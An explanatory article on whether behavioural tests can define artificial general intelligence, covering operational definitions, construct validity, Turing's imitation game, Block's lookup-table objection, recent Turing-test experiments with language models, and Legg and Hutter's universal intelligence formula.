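# Can behavioural tests define artificial general intelligence?

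## What a test measures and what a definition says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system whose intellectual abilities are about as broad as a human's. Unlike a chess program, an AGI would handle most of what people use their minds for, including tasks its builders never prepared it for. Researchers have never agreed on where the line falls, but most proposals draw it by what an observer can see a system do, such as hold a conversation that passes for a person's, earn reward in many environments, match a given share of people on many tasks, or pick up an unfamiliar game quickly. These criteria are practical because people can check them. Whether they can also define general intelligence is a separate question. Physicists and psychologists argued about whether a test can define what it measures, using length and IQ as examples, decades before anyone spoke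 of AGI.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about future wars, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that can do the work in almost any industrial or military operation that now needs a human intelligence. They did not have to resemble a brain or be "conscious", as long as they could replace human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. The earliest known definition was therefore mainly about behaviour. The exception is the requirement for complexity, which concerns what is inside the machine. Gubrud did not discuss a system that could do all the jobs but was less complex than a brain.

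Shane Legg came up with the same term independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". He found the title too controversial and asked friends for a better one, and Legg, a former employee, suggested "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001. The book's definition required an AGI to solve varied problems, learn to solve new ones and, unlike Gubrud's, have some self-understanding and self-control. Goertzel liked the term's similarity to *g*, the general factor that IQ tests are meant to capture, but conceded that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

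Proposed tests soon outnumbered definitions. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *What is AGI?* listed four "operational definitions", apparently in order of increasing difficulty. The first requires a program to convince half the judges that it is human in a 30-minute conversation with sound and pictures. The second requires a robot to walk into an average American house and work out how to make coffee. The third requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The fourth requires programs to be able to do the economically important jobs that people do for pay.

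### Defining a concept by its measurement

An operational definition defines a term by a procedure whose result settles whether the term applies. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, made the idea famous. He created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones and wonder what "pressure" meant where no instrument worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), philosophers and psychologists now commonly consider this position extreme and outdated.

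Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light on its way there and back. Bridgman held that these two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, which ought to have different names. He allowed scientists to keep one name if the methods gave the same numbers wherever both worked, but only as a practical convenience. Small details of the procedure might matter too. To measure a moving street car, someone has to board it with the measuring stick, and Bridgman asked whether it made a difference if they jumped on from behind or let the car pick them up in front.

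Einstein's work on simultaneity gave a good reason for this strictness. Earlier physicists spoke of distant events happening at the same time without specifying how to find out whether they did, and Einstein showed that the phrase had no fixed meaning until someone specified a method. People often talk about AGI without saying how to tell whether a system has it, so it helps to ask them which observation would settle the question.

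The standard objection, from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is that the doctrine multiplies concepts without end. Each new procedure for measuring length defines a new concept of length, so science can no longer tie many phenomena together with a few concepts. Applied to AGI, the doctrine implies that the coffee test and the degree test define two different properties, and that running the coffee test in a different kitchen might define a third. If a robot passed one test and failed the other, the results would not conflict, because the tests would measure different things.

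Donald Gillies, another philosopher of science, pointed out that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it measures what it should. The best-known example is the psychologist Edwin Boring's formula that intelligence is what the intelligence tests test. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) credits the formula with giving researchers something to measure, but objects that it excludes infants and people who cannot read. Chen also cites the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of roughly 5 to 25 points a generation. Many scholars doubt that people became so much more intelligent, but this doubt makes no sense if Boring's formula is taken strictly.

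Boring called the definition narrow and meant it as a starting point. Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his remark about synonymy went too far when read out of context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a milder reading from Uljana Feest's work on the psychologists who followed Bridgman. On this reading, researchers use an operational definition to state provisionally which observations they will count as signs of the thing they are studying. An operational definition of AGI in this sense is harmless and often useful, but it is a working rule for recognising AGI and leaves open what AGI is.

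### Litmus paper and protons

A theoretical definition is meant to state what the property is. The outcome of a particular test should then follow from the definition and facts about the test. By contrast, *Operationism*, a set of university lecture notes on Hempel, gives an operational definition of an acid as a substance that turns blue litmus paper red.

For centuries people recognised acids by such marks. Ruthenberg and Chang, in *Acidity*, mention sour taste, the fizzing of vinegar on lime, the corrosion of metals and the reddening of blue vegetable dyes. The theories came later and kept changing. In the 1780s Lavoisier thought that oxygen made substances acidic, and in 1810 Davy said that hydrogen did. Arrhenius (1887) defined acids as donors of hydrogen ions in water, and in 1923 Brønsted and Lowry widened this to any substance that can give up protons. IUPAC, the international body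 that standardises chemical terms, follows them in its glossary entry *acidity*, which defines the acidity of such a compound as its tendency to donate a hydron (a hydrogen nucleus).

The proton definition applies even to a gas that nobody has tested with litmus paper. It also explains why the test works, since litmus is a dye that changes colour when it takes up protons. And if a neutral red ink stains the paper, the definition lets a chemist say that the test gave a wrong result, whereas someone who defines acids by litmus has to call the ink an acid.

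The history of acids is more complicated than this comparison suggests. Lavoisier's theoretical definition, that acids contain oxygen, was wrong, and chemists could find this out because hydrochloric acid passes all the old tests but contains no oxygen. Tests and theories can therefore correct each other. Nor did chemists settle on a single definition. Also in 1923, Lewis defined acids by their capacity to accept a pair of electrons, which includes substances with no proton to donate, and IUPAC keeps a separate sense of "acidity" for them. Ruthenberg and Chang doubt that even the familiar pH scale measures everything "acidity" has meant.

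### Two distinctions that people run together

The distinction between operational and theoretical definitions is separate from the distinction between behavioural and mechanistic criteria. A behavioural criterion concerns only what a system does in given circumstances, while a mechanistic criterion also requires the system to work in a certain way inside. Operational and theoretical definitions differ in how they give a term its meaning. A theoretical definition can therefore describe behaviour. For example, the official definition of an acid refers to a *tendency* to donate protons, which is a matter of what a compound does in the presence of other substances, but the definition is not a test procedure.

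All four combinations are possible, as these made-up definitions of AGI illustrate.

| | Behavioural | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Operational** | It convinces half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that it is human. | An inspection of its files finds more than a set number of adjustable parameters. |
| **Theoretical** | It could learn any task that a person can learn. | It reaches its answers by building and revising a model of the world. |

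On one common reading, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a game of conversation offers a behavioural definition that can be carried out as a test. People overlook definitions that are behavioural but impossible to test in full. One example is "could learn any task that a person can learn". This definition is behavioural because two systems that would act alike in every circumstance get the same verdict, whatever is inside them. But no finite series of trials can test it in full, because there is no end to the tasks people can learn.

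Showing that an exam is a poor measure of AGI undermines an operational definition based on it, but may leave a behavioural definition intact. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, consider what a system accomplishes, not how, but they do not equate a mental faculty with a score. They warn that a set of tasks may fail to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure.

### Construct validity

Psychologists treat that warning as a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote that the issue arises whenever someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality that is not "operationally defined". The construct is the attribute that the psychologist assumes lies behind the scores, "evidenced by performance but distinct from it".

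Suppose, they wrote, that scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation is conclusive, but together they support the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, provided that this pattern is what the current theory of anxiety predicts.

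Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs with one another and, at some points, with observations. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. This also answers Bridgman, because two very different procedures measure the same thing if well-supported laws tie both to one construct. Psychologists can even come to trust a test over the standard by which they first judged it. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists kept the score and looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgment or holding back the child's work.

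The idea is hard to apply to machines. Cronbach and Meehl recalled a rule that a test still measures intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, but has poor validity if coaching improves only the score. Developers coach their systems on a very large scale, and Chen points out that training data are now so vast that it is hard to know how much they overlap with a given IQ test. A second problem is that the network around human intelligence rests on correlations among people, who tend to do well on one kind of subtest if they do well on another. Chen sees no guarantee that the same correlations hold for machines. Where they fail, an exam that measures general ability in a person may measure something much narrower in a program.

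Validation also requires agreement about the network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is invalid. People who use the term AGI often disagree in the same way. Gubrud used it for systems that could replace human workers, while the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book also required self-understanding, so no exam could be equally valid for both.

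### Evidence, sufficient conditions and what a property consists in

Even a good test does not settle how passing it relates to the property being tested. Passing could be evidence of the property, a sufficient condition for it, or what the property consists in. A litmus strip turning red makes it more probable that a sample is an acid, but this evidence can mislead. Being hydrochloric acid is sufficient for being an acid, but acidity does not consist in it, because vinegar is an acid too. On Brønsted's account, acidity consists in the tendency to give up protons.

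Proposals about AGI seldom make clear what kind of condition they offer. Goertzel's robot student reads most naturally as a sufficient condition. He will agree that AGI has arrived when a robot takes classes as humans do and gets its degree, but a system with no body might be an AGI without ever taking a class. Chess has lost its standing as a sign of general intelligence. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, though they added that some trick might produce excellent chess and teach nothing about thinking. In 1976 I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Machines overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, and hardly anyone concluded that general intelligence had arrived.

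It is more natural to say that people discovered a fact about chess, that a machine can play it superbly and be able to do almost nothing else. An operationalist can instead describe this as a change of definition, and a suspicious reader may call it moving the goalposts. But only someone who already meant more by general intelligence than winning at chess can describe it as a discovery.

### Four demands on a theoretical definition

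What the litmus definition lacked can serve as a standard for definitions of general intelligence. A theoretical definition should meet four demands.

1. **It covers untested cases.** "Would pass if someone tested it" goes part of the way, but it gives no answer for a system that cannot sit the test at all, such as a program without arms in the coffee test.
2. **It explains why a test works.** If making coffee in a strange kitchen is good evidence of general intelligence, the definition should help us see why. "It passed because it is an AGI" explains nothing when being an AGI just means passing.
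3. **It allows that a test may err.** A narrow system may pass because its training data held the answers, and a capable one may fail because it could not read the screen.
4. **Its verdicts do not hang on arbitrary choices.** A switch from metres to feet changes every number and leaves every comparison as it was, so it is harmless. If a different but equally reasonable choice of judges or scoring weights reverses the order of two systems, the ranking reflects that choice as much as the systems.

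The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had a similar list of criteria for "explication", his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives them as exactness, similarity to the old concept, fruitfulness in theory and, last in rank, simplicity. All are matters of degree. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gave up some similarity for a more fruitful concept. The first two demands above are largely ways of being fruitful. Exactness is weaker than the fourth demand, since "scores at least 70 per cent on this exam" is exact but arbitrary. Similarity has no counterpart among the four, so it has to be added as a separate condition. Chen imagines someone defining intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres. That definition covers untested runners and allows for a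 faulty stopwatch, but it has nothing to do with intelligence.

Carnap also held that no explication is *the* correct one, though some serve a purpose better than others. Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept in this way changes the subject instead of solving the problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from imprecise wording and disappear once the wording is made precise. Carnap split "probability" into two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and thought that no broader concept covered both. "General intelligence" could also split into two concepts, and then two definitions might each meet all four demands and still classify the same machine differently.

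## Turing's imitation game and Block's lookup-table machine

The best-known behavioural criterion for machine intelligence is conversation. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) begins with a guessing game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagines a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In what most people now call the Turing test, a judge has to tell a person from a machine.

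Turing had the players type their answers so that the interrogator could not see or hear them, because he did not want to penalise a machine for its appearance. The interrogator may raise any subject, and Turing's examples are requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, then takes half a minute over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred, whereas a machine that did arithmetic too well could reveal itself and lose the game.

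### What Turing claimed

Turing declined to define thinking. He wrote that if the meaning of "think" lay in how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he considered absurd. He called the question of whether machines think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed replacing it with a more exact question about the imitation game.

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that if the question "Can machines think?" has no meaning, nobody can say whether Turing's imitation game is a good substitute for it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) imagines someone proposing a test of computing square roots instead. We would reject that test because we already have some idea of what thinking is. Turing had partly conceded the point in 1950, when he wrote that he could not abandon the original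 question altogether because people would disagree about whether his substitution was appropriate. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said that the two questions were not the same but were near enough for the purpose.

Turing did not claim that passing the imitation game was necessary for thinking. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the judge would identify it as a machine at once. Turing called this objection very strong, but said that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. He was therefore willing to credit a machine that passed with thinking, but drew no conclusion about one that failed.

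Turing set no pass mark. The figures in his paper come from a forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats success in the game as a matter of stronger or weaker evidence. Success in many long games against skilled judges should make us much more confident that a machine is intelligent, and success in one short game only a little more, though Turing never said by how much. Goncalves (2020) argues that Turing can only have meant the game as a thought experiment. The game is not a definition of intelligence on any of these readings.

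### Turning the test into a definition

Others did treat the imitation game as a definition, and the philosopher Ned Block set out to refute them in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first made their position as strong as he could.

The crudest form of the definition counts a system as intelligent if and only if it passes the test when given it. Like any strict operational definition, this makes the test infallible. A behaviourist can avoid this by identifying intelligence with a disposition to pass, which a system can have even if it fails once through bad luck.

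The result also depends on the judge. A sharp judge may recognise an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style and mark it down, while a trusting one may accept a program like Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible its judges are.

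Block therefore dropped the judge and required only that the replies be "sensible", granting for the sake of argument that a behaviourist could define that word without mentioning intelligence. He also replaced the disposition with a capacity, because a paralysed person, or an intelligent machine with reasons to hide its intelligence, can have the capacity to reply sensibly without being disposed to. On this definition, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

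This definition is much better than "passes the test" because it covers systems that nobody has tested and allows for a judge being wrong, but it is still behavioural.

### A machine that only looks things up

Block's counterexample goes as follows.

1. Set a time limit, such as an hour. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
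2. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might answer as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and carries on in the same way.
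4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent by the definition.
5. Yet all it does is search a list. Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

If the last step is right, no capacity for sensible replies is enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same objection in 1956, in a remark quoted by Shieber.

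Block accepted that a being could be intelligent without working as we do. If Martians held conversations, wrote papers and made films like ours, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently. He ruled out only the lookup-table machine's way of producing behaviour. He thought its processing lacked a certain "richness", though he admitted that he could not say much about what that was. He could still reject a behavioural definition of intelligence, just as someone can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

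Nobody could build the machine. Suppose speakers use only 1,000 different words and the conversation lasts 100 words, which is less than a minute of talk. That gives 1,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>300</sup>, possible strings of words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block considered an estimate that counted only meaningful sentences, and it still came to 10<sup>1500</sup> strings for an hour of conversation. He also described a smaller machine that stores a tree with a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator supplies 50 of the 100 words in the short conversation, even the tree needs 1,000<sup>50</sup>, or 10<sup>150</sup>, branches.

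### Is the machine unintelligent, and whose intelligence is it?

A determined behaviourist can call the machine intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this less absurd than Block did, since the machine does process information, however inefficiently. But this view makes it hard to explain why we change our minds about people in similar cases. Block described a man, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns this stops admiring his chess, although every move was as good as it looked. Our ordinary concept of intelligence allows that a performance can mislead us about someone's intelligence because of how they produced it.

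*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour reveals this and that its inner workings do not matter. Anyone who defends this view has to say how the machine's behaviour differs from an intelligent speaker's, and Block designed the machine so that there would be no difference within the time limit.

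Block largely agreed with the objection that the test did detect intelligence, but the programmers' rather than the machine's. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block denied that the same holds for every machine that people build. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would work out answers that nobody had put there, and its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's is, whatever the parents contributed. A purely behavioural definition cannot distinguish a machine's own intelligence from its programmers' intelligence. Block also noted that the lookup-table machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so its lack of intelligence does not depend on its having makers.

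### Longer and different conversations

Asking the machine about this morning's news would not show that it lacks intelligence, because an intelligent person might not know the news either. The programmers could model its replies on an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. Tests of physical behaviour have the same problem. Block argued that an intelligent being's senses could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable inputs in a given time, so a long enough list could also control a robot. In principle, such a robot could make coffee in any kitchen by looking up each movement.

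A definition could instead require sensible replies for an unlimited time, which no fixed list can supply. People cannot supply them either, because they die. Block conceded that people could go on for ever if their memory, health and patience held out. To state that condition, however, a behaviourist has to refer to memory, motivation and the mechanisms that process language, so the definition is no longer about behaviour alone.

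### What physical impossibility proves

The strongest reply to Block relies on the size of the list. Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but asks what passing the test would prove in our universe.

The first part of the argument is an inference from a few conversations to a general capacity. Here, a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge samples *k* of these at random. If the machine lacks the capacity, the probability that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of the sample is less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. Real judges do not pick conversations at random from all the possible ones, so the numbers illustrate the reasoning and are not error rates for any actual test.

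The second part rules out memorisation. A few conversations take little space to store, but the space needed for half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Because English is fairly predictable, Shieber assumes that each word carries only about five bits, so there are about 2<sup>5*n*</sup> possible conversations of *n* words. Rounding up generously, he estimates that the universe can store at most 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A lookup table would exceed that after about 140 words. If the universe could store 10<sup>1000</sup> times as much, the limit would rise to only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

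The limit is lower still if the machine has to fetch its replies in time, because light needs billions of years to cross the universe, which puts most of that storage out of reach. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that a memorising machine could last at most about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

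This is a good argument that any machine that passes a serious test is doing more than reciting. As Shieber says, it doesn't show that the machine is intelligent, because there may be other unintelligent ways to pass. Block suggested one, a hybrid that combines a modest list with ELIZA's tricks and aims only to do as well as a bored, inattentive person.

Block replied to the objection from size that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A definition of intelligence has to state what intelligence is, so it must be right about imaginary cases as well as real ones. Even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys, we can imagine one with a heart and no kidneys, which shows that having a heart does not consist in having kidneys. Shieber and Block can both be right, since Shieber is defending the test as evidence of intelligence and Block is attacking a definition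 of it.

The obvious repair is to define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponentially large store. Block thought this conceded his point, because it makes the definition partly mechanistic. He also asked why only intelligent things would be able to converse, if that is in fact the case. Perhaps only a certain kind of cognitive structure can produce so many replies from so little memory. If so, he argued, we should identify intelligence with that structure, because it explains the conversation.

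Not everyone thinks such an explanation is needed. Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. It might be like a cold, which has a hidden cause and symptoms that can be faked, or like fluency in Italian. Someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour cannot be faking fluency, because speaking that way is what fluency is. An hour of Italian from a lookup table would raise the same doubt about fluency that Block raised about intelligence, although the comparison is attractive, not least because we credit other people with intelligence based on their behaviour alone.

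### The Chinese room

People often mention Block's machine together with the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match symbols to symbols and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, since a computer does nothing that he does not do in the room. A common reply is that he is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands Chinese.

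Searle's argument is about understanding, and he means it to cover every program, however sophisticated. Block's argument is about intelligence, in the sense of thought or reason, and his main example is a program that only retrieves stored responses. Block thought that some symbol-manipulating systems would be intelligent. Someone who defines AGI by the range of problems a system can work out could agree with Searle that the room understands nothing and still call it generally intelligent, but they could not call Block's machine generally intelligent, because it only looks up its answers.

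### Machines that pass

For decades no program came close to passing a serious test. That changed with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. When the partner was a model, players recognised it only 60% of the time.

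In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran an experiment that UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* calls the first rigorous test of language models by Turing's own method. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants, some students and others recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some models received a persona prompt, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Others received only basic instructions. ELIZA served as a baseline.

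| System | Persona prompt | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed. If judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have picked it as the human about half the time. They picked it 73% of the time, so they evidently noticed a difference but mistook it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

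The models were certainly not lookup tables like Block's machine. Llama 3.1 contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's reckoning, a lookup table of that size could cover a conversation of eight or nine words. Block's worry about judges is more relevant. The judges were not guessing at random, since they picked ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time, but ELIZA still did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write software and answer exam questions. The persona prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's score, though a few lines about slang and shyness are very unlikely to have doubled its intelligence.

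Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and does not directly test intelligence. Jones told UC San Diego that with the right prompts the models can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reject the test as a criterion for AGI on similar grounds.

Later experiments varied the language, the judges and the medium. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail the imitation game in Finnish, because Finnish is scarcer than English in training data and its colloquial form is very different from the written one. The model wrote its own persona prompt, and the games, which had no time limit, lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided, so the model passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen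 had set in advance. But the experiment was small, and its results are also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as wrong in the long run.

The judges' methods may be more informative than the score. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a person, but they were wrong more often than right in rounds where they relied on language. They did better when they tested for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, which depends on the judges as well as the machine. In an earlier experiment with rock climbers, a model used the slang correctly and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

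Different judges can reach different verdicts on the same transcript. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave Jones and Bergen's transcripts to language models and asked them to pick out the human side. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78% of the time, which suggests that the transcripts held clues that many people had missed. With spoken dialogues, by contrast, people did better than AI judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of the recordings correctly, while nine AI judges averaged 45%.

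## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Judges in the imitation game compare a machine with a person, so a machine that thought well but unlike us would lose. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots. Shane Legg had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had worked out a mathematical theory of an ideal agent. They could not use IQ, because it compares a person with other people, and machines have no stable population to compare against. They wanted an absolute scale, so they proposed a formula.

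### From expert definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence and began with ten by psychologists. Alfred Binet emphasized good sense and adapting to circumstances, W. V. Bingham the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg skill in achieving whatever you want in life. In all of them, an individual deals with an environment and succeeds or fails at some goal. Most also stress learning, which implies that the individual will face unexpected situations. Legg and Hutter combined these elements into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Chen counts this kind of definition among the closest to a consensus.

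The derivation is less neutral than it looks. Legg and Hutter picked ten definitions that they thought took a similar perspective. They also quote a statement by 52 experts, who describe intelligence as a mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat these capacities as means of achieving goals and define intelligence as their effect, whatever capacities produce it, which makes the definition behavioural. A psychologist who thinks that intelligence *is* the capacity to reason and learn could accept the experts' statement and still reject Legg and Hutter's definition.

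### Agents, environments and rewards

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter used the framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent and an environment take turns, with the environment sending an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responding with an action. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible observation and reward in the same way. The framework does not specify how either of them works inside, so π could describe a program or a person pressing keys.

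In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess.

Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because they did not want to assume that every agent understands language. A trainer can similarly teach a dog a trick by feeding it when it gets the trick right. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. A game of chess, a maze and an algebra exam can therefore be treated as different environments.

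What counts as doing well in an environment depends on how much we value early success. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Researchers usually settle such cases with a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. But each choice of rate gives a different measure, and Legg and Hutter wanted only one. They therefore admitted only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, however long the agent goes on. How much an early reward is worth is then part of the environment. The agent's performance in the environment, V, is its expected total reward:

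V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> = E(r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + r<sub>3</sub> + …) ≤ 1

Legg and Hutter's "wide range" is every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, such as a coin toss, because a computer can calculate the probability of each outcome without being able to predict the result. Legg and Hutter call this the largest reasonable set, since no computer can test an agent in an environment that no computer can simulate.

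### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so an average cannot give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

IQ tests already reward this preference. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but then gives 58. The examiner marks 58 wrong only because its rule is more complicated. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that reason like the examiner to do better on average, though not in every case. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one by one. A player must say "Yes" to get each note and loses it by saying "No". An intelligent player has learned this by the thirteenth note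 and says "Yes" without hesitation, not knowing that the man will shoot anyone who accepts that one. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say "No" and survive by luck.

Legg and Hutter measured simplicity using Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because there is almost certainly no program for it much shorter than the string itself. An environment is simple if a short program can describe it.

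Each environment gets the weight 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program, so every extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weight equals the chance of producing the shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is its performance in each environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and added up over the set E of all the permitted environments:

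Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A generalist that earned 0.8, 0.5 and 0 in them would score about 0.26. A specialist that earned nothing in the two simpler ones and a perfect 1 in the most complex would score about 0.03.

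Legg and Hutter chose to weight environments by the complexity of their description, not by their difficulty, because Occam's razor concerns how an agent should model the world. Go, for example, has short rules but is very hard to play well. An environment with a complex description can be trivial if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

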